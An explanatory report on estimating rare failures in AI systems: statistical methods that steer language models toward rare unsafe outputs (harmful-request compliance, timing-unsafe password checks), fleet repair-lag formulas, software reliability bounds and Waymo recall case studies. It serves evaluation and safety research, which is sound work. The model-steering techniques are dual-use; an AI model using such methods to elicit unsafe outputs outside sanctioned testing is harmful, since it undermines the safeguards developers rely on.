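Yang and colleagues made the altered model by training a copy of the original. Each training step rewarded the copy for getting closer to the failure and penalised it for moving away from the original. Without the penalty, the copy would end up failing in only one easy way. Their program strengthened the penalty automatically when the weights became too uneven. After training, they sampled answers from the copy and used the weights to calculate how often the original would have failed.

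The researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small and on a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the "failures" were harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular word. GPT-2 Small uses the word "Sorceress" in about 6 of every 100,000 short continuations of "Once upon a time". The researchers chose such events because they could check the answers. A model calculates the probability of every word at every step, so even a continuation without "Sorceress" shows how likely the word was at each step.

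For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million, in continuations of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes a lot of computing, but the method still used about 950 times less than plain sampling.

The advantage was much smaller for events that could happen in more ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, the method reduced the computing needed by a factor of 11 at best. For more common events, it was less efficient than plain sampling. Estimating the probability of three words in a fixed order, which occurred once in 10,000 continuations, took more than twice as much computing. Real failures can usually happen in many ways, so the savings for single words probably overstate what the method would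 save in practice.

Reichherzer and colleagues found a cheaper way to make a model fail, for cases where a developer has already trained it not to. They compared the model before and after this training and pushed its token probabilities in the opposite direction. In symbols, if M is the earlier model and N the later one, the altered model has

log p = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + a constant

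Setting α to −1 gives the later model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α from −1 to 0 undoes the training, and raising it above 0 moves the model further in the same direction, past the earlier model.

One of their examples was a line of code that checks a secret password. The safe version always takes the same time, but an ordinary comparison can take longer when more of the password is right, which helps an attacker guess it. Two thousand samples from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, typically contained no unsafe answers either before or after the extra training. With α at 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers were unsafe. The researchers used the token probabilities of those 124 answers to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate was changing with α, then extrapolated linearly to estimate the failure rates of the two real models.

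Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates the researchers had measured directly, for failures as rare as about one in 100,000. Each batch needed about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands. The method works only for failures that earlier training has suppressed, and the tester needs the token probabilities of both models.

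Under-coverage badly distorted some importance-sampling estimates in the same experiments. For one programming task, the altered model produced none of the failing programs that had appeared in direct tests. Two importance-sampling estimates were about 60 and 75 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 1.3 times too high. Other straight-line estimates were less accurate, including one about eight times too low and another five times too high. The researchers could tell which estimates suffered from poor coverage only because they had also run the direct tests, which a developer would be using importance sampling to avoid.

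### Splitting

Splitting leaves the system unchanged and uses more of the testing budget on runs that seem to be heading for a failure. If a one-in-a-million failure has six stages, a run that reaches one stage might have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. The tester can estimate each of the six chances from a thousand runs, or 6,000 in total, and multiply them to estimate the probability of the failure. With plain sampling, the tester would need several million runs to see the failure a few times.

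*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to partly written answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01, and the tester wants to know how often a story becomes toxic. After a few words, 95 look harmless and 5 look menacing. The tester randomly selects 50 of the harmless stories to keep and copies menacing ones until there are also 50 of those. Each harmless story now has a weight of 0.019 and each menacing one a weight of 0.001, so the groups keep their original totals of 0.95 and 0.05. The model continues all 100 stories, and the tester repeats the sorting at intervals. If only two menacing stories end up toxic, each with a weight of 0.001, the estimated probability is 0.002.

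This procedure gives the right answer on average however the tester sorts the stories, but bad sorting can make individual estimates much less reliable. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, Liu and colleagues found that random sorting was about five times less efficient than plain sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score of the unfinished story was also worse than plain sampling, because a story's first few words seldom show how it will continue. Grouping the stories by the model's internal activity at first and switching to the toxicity score later worked best.

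Even that was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The average over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but the spread between runs was larger than the value itself, so a developer who ran the method once could get an estimate that was far off. The researchers also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B would comply with harmful requests, and their best version beat two competing methods. But those failures occurred between 2.5 and 38 times per 1,000 answers, which is often enough for an ordinary test to find them.

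Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the numbers inside very small language models. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a given token as the most likely next one, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their program moved in stages through possible internal states of the model, each closer to the state that produces the token, rather than searching for suitable text. Earlier researchers had provided reference values by running more than four billion random inputs through each model.

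Methods that searched for the text itself often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. Another existing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates for individual tokens were more scattered. Some were much too low because the statistical model of the internal states did not match the real states.

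Parulekar and Liu found that splitting usually did best when underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates were much worse. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates and accept some false alarms.

### How far the methods reach

The four papers measured different kinds of events, so their figures give only a rough comparison:

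| Paper | Method | Models | Rarest events tested | Saving over plain sampling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Importance sampling with a retrained copy | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for very rare single words; a loss for commoner events | Misses ways of failing that the copy rarely produces |
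| Reichherzer and colleagues | Extrapolation from an altered model | Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled answers instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Needs earlier training against the failure, and a straight line |
| Liu and colleagues | Splitting of unfinished answers | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and another model of similar size | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times at best in the story test | Loses to plain sampling if the sorting is poor |
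| Parulekar and Liu | Splitting of internal states | Models with 1 to 4 layers | About 1 in a billion | Compared with other special methods only | Scattered estimates, some much too low |

A fifth approach edits complete answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours unusual stories. Because each story is a modified version of the last, the program can take a long time to reach a failure that looks quite different. When Yang and colleagues gave this method somewhat more computing than their own, it recorded no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

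The results for one-in-a-billion events come from models with at most a few billion parameters and continuations of no more than 50 tokens. But Yang and colleagues began with the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's database. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in a day, and each one adds a factor to the weight. It also receives replies from other computers, and a tester who makes unusual replies more common has to know how often they occur in real use. The published tests give little reason to trust an estimate for such an agent.

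For now, tail estimation works best for short answers to known prompts, when a program can recognise the failure and the tester can read the model's token probabilities. Developers can do this with their own models. Outside auditors can do it with models whose weights are public, but usually not with commercial models that they can only query.

### Failures that nobody has defined

All these methods start with a definition of the failure. The tests defined it using a keyword, a score from a toxicity classifier, or a program that detects an unsafe comparison. Dorman and colleagues make defining the event the first of three stages in their framework, followed by estimating how often it occurs and studying examples of it. Without a definition, a program cannot identify which answers to count or which direction to push the model in.

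Pushing a model towards one failure can also hide others. In the driving example, the simulator that produced more falling loads also produced fewer deer. If the tester had defined a failure as a crash caused by a falling load, nobody would have noticed that the deer were missing. An ordinary sample of trips has no such bias, and a person looking through it may notice an unexpected problem if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

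Liu and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by changing the definition after sampling. They first estimated how often a story would exceed a high toxicity score, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the true probability was about 29 in 100,000. Two methods that had pushed the model towards the original target gave estimates of about 11 and 12 in 100,000, while splitting gave 28 to 33, because it had kept drawing every word from the original model. Saved samples can therefore remain useful when a developer's idea of harm changes. But someone still had to write the new definition, which used the same toxicity score.

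A developer could define failure very broadly, for example as "anything a sensible person would object to", and have another language model flag answers that fit the definition. As in ordinary tests, however, false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases of a one-in-a-million failure. A program that searches for answers the model would flag will also find answers flagged by mistake. Reading the results would separate the mistakes from the real failures, and might reveal a problem that nobody had named, but the estimated probability of failure would include the false alarms too.

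A developer who has never thought of overturned lorries will not simulate one, and will probably learn that the system mishandles them only when a driver reports it.

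## How quickly can a fleet reveal and remove rare errors?

Once a driver has reported the overturned lorry, the developer can correct every other car before most of them meet one. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that if developers promptly correct the causes of new errors, the chance of any one agent meeting a given error is at most 1/N, where N is the number of agents. He gave no derivation, but the limit follows if a fix reaches every copy immediately after the first occurrence. The error then happens at most once in the whole fleet, so each of N equally exposed agents has at most a 1/N chance of meeting it.

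Agents are seldom equally exposed. If only 1,000 of a million cars ever use the motorways where lorries overturn, each of those cars has a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 and the rest have none. The one-in-a-million figure is then correct only as a fleet average. A larger problem is the assumption that errors are repaired "promptly", because repairs take time and the fleet keeps working in the meantime.

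### What a delay costs

Suppose each agent meets the error at a rate of λ per day and the repair lag is L days. The first occurrence comes after 1/(Nλ) days, on average. During the next L days, the fleet meets the error another NλL times, on average. The expected number of occurrences before the fix is therefore

1 + NλL

and dividing by N gives the expected number for each agent:

1/N + λL

For an error this rare, the expected number of occurrences per agent is nearly equal to the probability that a given agent ever meets it. The 1/N bound is the first term alone. The second term does not contain N, so a larger fleet does not reduce it.

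Take an error that an agent meets once in 10 million days of use, and a lag of 14 days:

| Agents | Average wait for the first occurrence | Occurrences before the fix | Risk per agent | Occurrences with a one-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 days | 1.01 | 101 in a million | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 10 days | 2.4 | 2.4 in a million | 1.1 |
| 100 million | 2.4 hours | 141 | 1.4 in a million | 11 |

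Increasing the fleet from 10,000 agents to a million cuts each agent's risk from this error by a factor of about 42. Increasing it again to 100 million cuts the remaining risk by only about 40%, because the λL term stays at 1.4 in a million regardless of fleet size. The two terms are equal when N is 1/(λL), here about 714,000 agents. In fleets much larger than that, only a shorter lag reduces the risk much further.

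Repair still prevents most occurrences of the error in the largest fleet. Without it, 100 million agents would encounter the error about 36,500 times in ten years, compared with 141 times if the developer fixes it after two weeks. But those 141 occurrences still harm people, and their number grows in proportion to the fleet even though the risk to each agent barely changes. Even an instant fix would leave one occurrence, so faster repair doesn't help with an error whose first occurrence is unacceptable.

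These figures are averages, and when an average is small, the actual number can easily be well above or below it. In the fleet of a million, the error has about a 25% chance of never recurring during the two weeks and about a 5% chance of recurring at least four times.

The lag includes the time taken to notice the error, find its cause, change the model, test the change and distribute it. In a staged release, some copies receive the fix later than others, so L in the formula is an average over the copies. If an update spreads at a steady pace over four days, the average copy stays exposed to the error for two of them.

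Fleet size also affects how long the developer should spend testing the fix. During an extra week of testing, the error would occur about 70 more times in the fleet of 100 million, but less than once on average in the fleet of a million. A developer with a very large fleet therefore has a strong reason to limit the damage first, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, and then prepare a proper repair. Waymo operates its own driverless taxis, so it can keep them off the road until they have the fix, whereas a developer whose customers own the copies may have to wait for the customers to install the fix.

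### Missed reports and failed repairs

The formula so far assumes that the developer notices the first occurrence and that the first fix works. Let d be the probability that the developer notices a given occurrence, and q the probability that an attempted fix succeeds. It takes 1/d occurrences, on average, before the developer notices one. The fleet then meets the error another NλL times while waiting for the fix. If the fix fails, the whole process starts again, and it takes 1/q attempts, on average, to succeed. The expected total becomes

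(1/d + NλL)/q

where L now runs from the first occurrence that the developer notices to the installation of the attempted fix.

If the developer notices one in ten occurrences, and four in five fixes work, the expected number of occurrences rises from 2.4 to about 14 in the fleet of a million and from 141 to about 188 in the fleet of 100 million. Poor detection does proportionately more harm in the smaller fleet because most of the larger fleet's occurrences already happened during the lag.

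The formula assumes that every occurrence has the same chance of being noticed, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. It also assumes that every attempted fix has the same chance of success, and that a failed fix does not change how often the error occurs. These assumptions seldom hold for real repairs. A developer may fail several times in a row after misunderstanding the cause, or may do better on each attempt by collecting more examples.

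An average value of d can also be badly misleading. Suppose users notice half of a system's errors every time they occur and the other half only once in 100 occurrences. The developer will learn of the first half after one occurrence and the second half after an average of 100, so the overall average is about 50. The average d is about 0.5, which would suggest only two occurrences.

A large fleet also shows sooner whether a repair worked. In the fleet of a million, an unrepaired error would occur once every ten days. If 30 days pass without it after the repair, the developer can be fairly confident that the fix had some effect, because there would be only a 5% chance of this if the fix had done nothing. The fleet of 100 million provides the same evidence in about seven hours. If the developer notices only a tenth of occurrences, the waits rise to 300 days and three days. Replaying the original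 case is much faster, but it doesn't test variations, such as a lorry lying on its other side.

### Many hidden faults

A real system has many undiscovered faults, and nobody knows how often each will cause a failure. Finding and removing them makes the system more reliable, which engineers call reliability growth. Most methods of predicting this growth extend a curve fitted to past failures, which works better over the short term than the long term. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield instead calculated the highest failure rate that could remain, using only the number of faults at the start.

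Consider one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per unit of exposure. If the developer removes it as soon as it causes a failure, the probability that it is still present after exposure T is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore

λe^(−λT)

A frequent fault contributes little, because it has almost certainly gone. A very infrequent one has probably survived, but also contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The greatest contribution comes from somewhere in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives e^(−λT)(1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. Substituting this value back gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that on average, whatever its rate, so k faults together can contribute at most

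k/(eT)

Suppose a system starts with 1,000 faults and its fleet performs a billion tasks in the first year. At the end of that year, the expected failure rate is at most 1,000/(2.718 × 1 billion), or one failure in about 2.7 million tasks. The faults that add most to this expected rate are those that occur about once in a billion tasks, and each has a 37% chance of surviving the year.

At a billion tasks a year, this limit corresponds to about 368 failures a year. A fleet ten times as large would find more of the faults in its first year, and its limit per task would be ten times lower. But it would also perform ten times as many tasks, so its limit would still be about 368 failures a year. A fleet of constant size that has operated for y years has a limit of k/(ey) failures a year, however many copies it contains. Individual users benefit from the larger fleet, but the developer may not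 see fewer incidents.

The same formula shows why high reliability takes so long to reach by repair alone. A system with 1,000 faults might need 368 billion tasks of use to guarantee an average of a billion tasks between failures. This is consistent with the diminishing returns that Littlewood and Strigini found in the command and control system.

Real systems usually do better than the limit, since they reach it only if every fault has exactly the most troublesome rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the rates are instead spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the limit is too high by a factor of about 4. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) justifies a lower limit from the way programs run. A computer reaches a given piece of code by taking one branch after another, so the chance of reaching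 it is a product of many probabilities. Such products tend to follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. With the spread typical of complex software, the lower limit is a third to a half of k/(eT). A neural network does not have branches of this kind, so a developer has less reason to rely on the lower limit for a language model.

### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the developer corrects every fault at its first failure, that corrections do not change the other faults or add new ones, and that people keep using the system in the same way. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions fail. If engineers need to see m failures before they can diagnose a fault, the limit becomes m times higher. If a correction introduces a new fault, the exposure for that fault counts only from the correction. For example, when the system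 reaches a billion tasks, a fault introduced by an update at 900 million has had only 100 million tasks in which to cause a failure, so its limit is ten times that of an original fault. The difference shrinks with further use, unless another update arrives first.

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, were more cautious about repairs. They described reliability growth models as sophisticated trend fitting, which will not capture a sudden reversal when a fix fails or introduces a new fault. They noted that Britain's nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. Under that rule, T returns to zero at every update.

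Changes in use can be equally disruptive. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with records from telephone switching equipment in Brazil's Tropico-R family, which they assumed had 175 faults. At times the equipment ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound required. But its reliability fell again after long use, apparently when new switches went into service and met conditions that the older ones had not. A fleet's reliability can also fall as it gains customers, because they may use the system in new ways.

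In a controlled experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 distinct faults between them, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. The one interval far below it came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. These comparisons support the formula but are a fairly easy test of it, because Bishop and Bloomfield used the known number of faults in the experiment and, for the field data, added 50% to the number engineers had found. A developer making a forecast before release has neither count and must estimate k.

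It is unclear what k would mean for a neural network. A programmer can often trace a failure to a few wrong lines, but a language model's mistakes come from billions of weights, and correcting one mistake by further training may remove several similar ones or create others. Bishop and Bloomfield considered a case with infinitely many faults, each infinitely infrequent. Testing and correction would then leave the failure rate unchanged, because each repair would remove a negligible part of it. Similarly, if a model's errors are mostly one-offs, its developer could fix a thousand of them and hardly reduce its error rate.

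### How faults were distributed at IBM

The most useful evidence about the spread of fault rates is old. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of the faults that customers had encountered in the company's software. According to Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. They sorted his results into eight groups, which fall into four pairs:

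| Years of use between failures | Share of fixes | Share of the failures a typical user would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 to 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

More than half of the failures came from about one fault in seventy. The distribution was nearly the same in all nine products, although they included systems as different as an operating system and a Cobol compiler.

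A test of one machine could not realistically reveal a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use, but across 10,000 machines the fault would appear about twice a year. IBM could learn of such faults only because so many customers ran the same software.

Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. He concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults, which appeared early in a product's life. Once the software had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to fix most of the remaining faults only after they caused a problem, because preparing and installing fixes cost money and a fix could introduce a new fault.

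A customer who repairs a fault with a mean time between failures of 5,000 years avoids a 1-in-5,000 chance of failure in the coming year. If the fix has a 1-in-100 chance (an illustrative figure) of causing some other failure in that year, installing it makes a failure 50 times more likely than leaving the fault alone.

Part of this argument is weaker now that a download costs the customer almost nothing. But the fix can still introduce new faults, and a larger fleet does not automatically make it more worthwhile. In a fleet of 100 million, the repair would prevent 20,000 failures a year, but a bad update would reach all 100 million copies. The developer of a large fleet can afford to test the fix thoroughly and will learn quickly if it has caused trouble. Severity can also reverse the conclusion, since a fix that might freeze a few screens is worth installing if it prevents even a very infrequent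 fatal crash.

Cobb and Mills went further and claimed that most of the failures Adams studied came from attempts to fix earlier ones. They gave no figures, and they were arguing for a development method intended to avoid such repairs, so the claim should be treated with caution. More informatively, they calculated from Adams's distribution that the next fix found by testing on representative use would lengthen the time between failures more than 20 times as much as the next fix found by coverage testing. Coverage testing tries to exercise every path through a program, however seldom users take it. Ordinary use by a fleet directs repairs in much the same way as testing on representative use.

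Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called Adams's data set tiny but pointed out that it is one of the few public ones to include how much customers used the software. IBM recorded this because it charged by machine usage. Later data sets mostly count downloads, installations or page views, which are poor measures of use. Faults in language models may not follow the same distribution as those in IBM's mainframe software, but a developer can reasonably expect a few faults to cause a large share of the failures.

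### Errors that nobody reports

All of these calculations depend on somebody noticing the failure. IBM's customers had good reason to complain when a machine stopped working, but software can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a computer may store an incorrect value and fail because of it only much later. They also described users of office software who could not tell a fault from their own misunderstanding and often blamed themselves, so they saw nothing to report.

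Suppose two faults each occur once in a million tasks. One crashes the program, and users always report it. The other produces a believable but incorrect figure, which users recognise as wrong once in 1,000 occurrences. After ten million tasks, the developer has almost certainly fixed the crash. The incorrect figure has appeared about ten times, and there is a 99% chance that nobody has reported it. After a billion tasks and about 1,000 incorrect figures, there is still a 37% chance that the developer doesn't know about the second fault.

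Repair therefore changes which kinds of errors remain as well as how many. Developers remove the conspicuous ones, so a growing share of the rest are errors that users do not recognise. The number of reports can fall steadily while the number of incorrect figures stays the same. In the worst-case bound, a fault that the developer notices with probability d at each occurrence can contribute up to 1/(deT) instead of 1/(eT). This limit is a thousand times higher if d is 0.001, and there is no limit if d is zero.

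Developers can look for failures themselves instead of waiting for complaints. If a developer checks a random one in 1,000 of a system's outputs and always recognises the error, d rises from zero to 0.001. The error in the earlier table would then occur about 1,000 times, on average, before the developer first saw it. That would take about 27 years in the fleet of a million agents and 100 days in the fleet of 100 million.

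A company may also notice an error and not fix it. Littlewood and Strigini complained that office software companies carried reported faults over into the next release while adding features to attract buyers. Many functions had so few users that their faults were hard to find and not worth paying to repair. They noted that a large customer base lowers the cost of thorough repair per customer, but a company can just as easily use the savings to cut prices or increase profits.

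## Have updates after rare events worked in driverless cars?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has updated its whole fleet several times after unusual incidents. It has to report the dates to a regulator, so the repair lag can be measured. Four errors that Waymo dealt with between September 2025 and November 2026 show how well such repairs work.

Two of the errors, driving past stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes, happened again after Waymo had updated every car. When its cars had trouble with flooded roads, Waymo responded the same day by restricting where they could drive, but it was still working on a permanent fix more than two weeks later. It finished an update for police officers' hand signals in November 2026, too recently to tell whether it works.

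### From an incident to an update

Waymo learns of incidents by monitoring its cars and from police, passengers, schools and journalists. Its Field Safety Committee decides what to do first. The committee may restrict operation, for example by keeping the cars off freeways or out of certain areas during heavy rain. Meanwhile, engineers look for the cause, change the software and test the change. The company then sends the new version to the fleet in stages.

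A second body, the Safety Board, decides whether to conduct a recall. Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify the owners and provide a remedy. This procedure is called a recall, and it is the same whether the remedy is a download or a new brake part. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA therefore calls a software problem a safety recall under federal law. A headline about 3,800 recalled robotaxis does not necessarily mean that any were taken off the road.

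A recall can also come months after the repair. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that a recall in May 2025 followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the defect affected only software older than the release of 7 November 2024. The repair therefore came at least 22 months after the first collision and six months before the recall. Waymo had already recalled cars twice in 2024, once after two of them misjudged the movement of a towed vehicle and once after a car hit a utility pole. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the freeway recall of June 2026 as the company's sixth, so the two it filed that November were its seventh and eighth.

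### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and drivers have to wait until it has finished. Waymo's cars usually waited. They also had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

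This was a regression, since the feature had not caused the problem before the update. Waymo installed the new release widely in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations and no collisions to the error.

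The repair lag was 56 days. Waymo took 38 days to reach the decision, another six to begin installing the fix and 12 to finish. Downloading software to thousands of cars was a small part of the delay.

Waymo listed no restriction on operation during those eight weeks, though the Austin school district in Texas asked for one and was still asking in January. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have prevented most encounters with school buses, but it would also have cut taxi service by more than eight hours a day.

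Waymo's cars probably began passing stopped school buses before 22 September. Its engineers found the cause while studying an increase in the rate of these events, which suggests that some had happened earlier. In October 2025, NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, based on its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's two million miles a week. 22 September is the date of the first event that Waymo traced to this cause. If there were other causes, removing this one would not stop all the incidents.

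### Would a test have caught it?

At that weekly rate, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles from 22 September to 17 November. The first event and the 12 citations make 13 known cases, or about one every 1.2 million miles, so the error was rare relative to the distance driven.

The error may have been routine if it is counted per school bus encountered instead of per mile. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles (an invented figure). On that assumption, the error occurred at about one bus in 123. A simulated test with 300 varied encounters would have had a 91% chance of producing the error at least once, and nobody would have had to drive three million miles to find 300 buses. But the developer would have needed to think of testing how the cars behave while they wait at a bus, as well as whether they stop.

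### After the school bus fix

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district did not think the problem was over. It had documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo had assured it of a fix. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. This delay cannot explain the incidents that followed in the new year. By late January, the district had counted 23 illegal passes, according to Education Week (2026).

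The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated incidents on 12 and 14 January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on the first. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to remote assistance staff: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

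In this case, the driving software correctly stopped the car, but a staff member then gave it the wrong answer. Such a mistake can endanger a child crossing the road much as a software error can. Updating how the software handles priority vehicles would not prevent it. Waymo could train its staff better, or program the car not to pass a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the staff reply.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

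### How many buses did the cars meet?

Neither of these statements shows how well the fix worked, because neither includes the exposure. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the completed fix, and almost a year, including roughly 35 weeks of school, between the fix and the inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. Most incidents would then have happened after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by about two-thirds, from 2.5 to less than 0.9 per school week.

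A weekly rate can mislead too. If Waymo's service had grown and its cars met twice as many school buses each week, the rate per bus would have fallen by about five-sixths. If Waymo had instead routed its cars away from schools and they met only a quarter as many, the rate per bus would have risen by more than a third. The same 50 incidents are consistent with both cases, so an investigator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix.

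The numbers from Austin are too small to show whether updates worked. The school district counted 19 incidents in about 14 weeks of school up to late November, and four more in about six weeks of school from then to late January. The weekly rate halved, but if the underlying rate had not changed, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance of four or fewer of the 23 incidents falling in those last six weeks.

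Waymo's statement about citations has similar weaknesses. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Not every incident leads to a citation, and the first known one did not. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district can count incidents that police never saw. Where buses have no cameras, incidents can go unreported.

Incidents continued after the update, so it did not remove every cause of the behaviour. These incidents don't establish whether the update greatly reduced the behaviour or hardly changed it.

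### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car and didn't stop it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted operation the same day. It changed its maps and weather rules so that the cars would avoid places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars.

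Restricting operation leaves the mistake in the software but means the cars meet fewer situations that trigger it. Waymo could do this within hours because it only had to know roughly where and when the mistake could happen, and did not have to understand it first. The restriction also limited service less than the one the Austin school district wanted, since fast roads flood much less often than children go to school.

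The method depends on predicting the danger, so a weather rule helps less when a drain blocks after a short storm than when a forecast gives warning. In May, Hawkins reported in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (2026) that Waymo was pausing service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of concerns about flooded roads. The restrictions of 20 April had evidently not been enough in those cities.

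Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed its report on 6 May. A pause can keep passengers safe while it lasts, but it doesn't teach the cars to recognise an impassable road.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case began with one incident in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operation recognised and responded to closures.

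On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger on one trip that month, said that the car sped up among the construction signs, that police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

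Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to return cars to freeways on 25 June, and finished updating all 3,871 affected cars on 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

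The 13 incidents happened on only three days. Cars with the same software were meeting the same closures, so one mistake could repeat many times in a night. This is a small common-cause failure. Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages during a power cut in San Francisco, which affected much more of the city than the closures did. The 13 incidents provide much less statistical evidence than 13 independent ones would, because seven of them may reflect a single arrangement of cones.

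The clustering also makes the first few days of the lag unusually important. If Waymo had kept its cars off the affected freeways after the single incident on 11 April, it would probably have prevented the five incidents on 19 April. Waymo did act after a single incident in the case of the flooded road.

The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which covers the company's next recall filing, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The cars had failed to recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the same filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

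Waymo had narrowed its freeway operation on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents. It added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* lists the incidents that the department cited, including three cars that entered construction zones in Burlingame. On 18 November, Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, and the next day it filed the second recall, for 4,488 cars.

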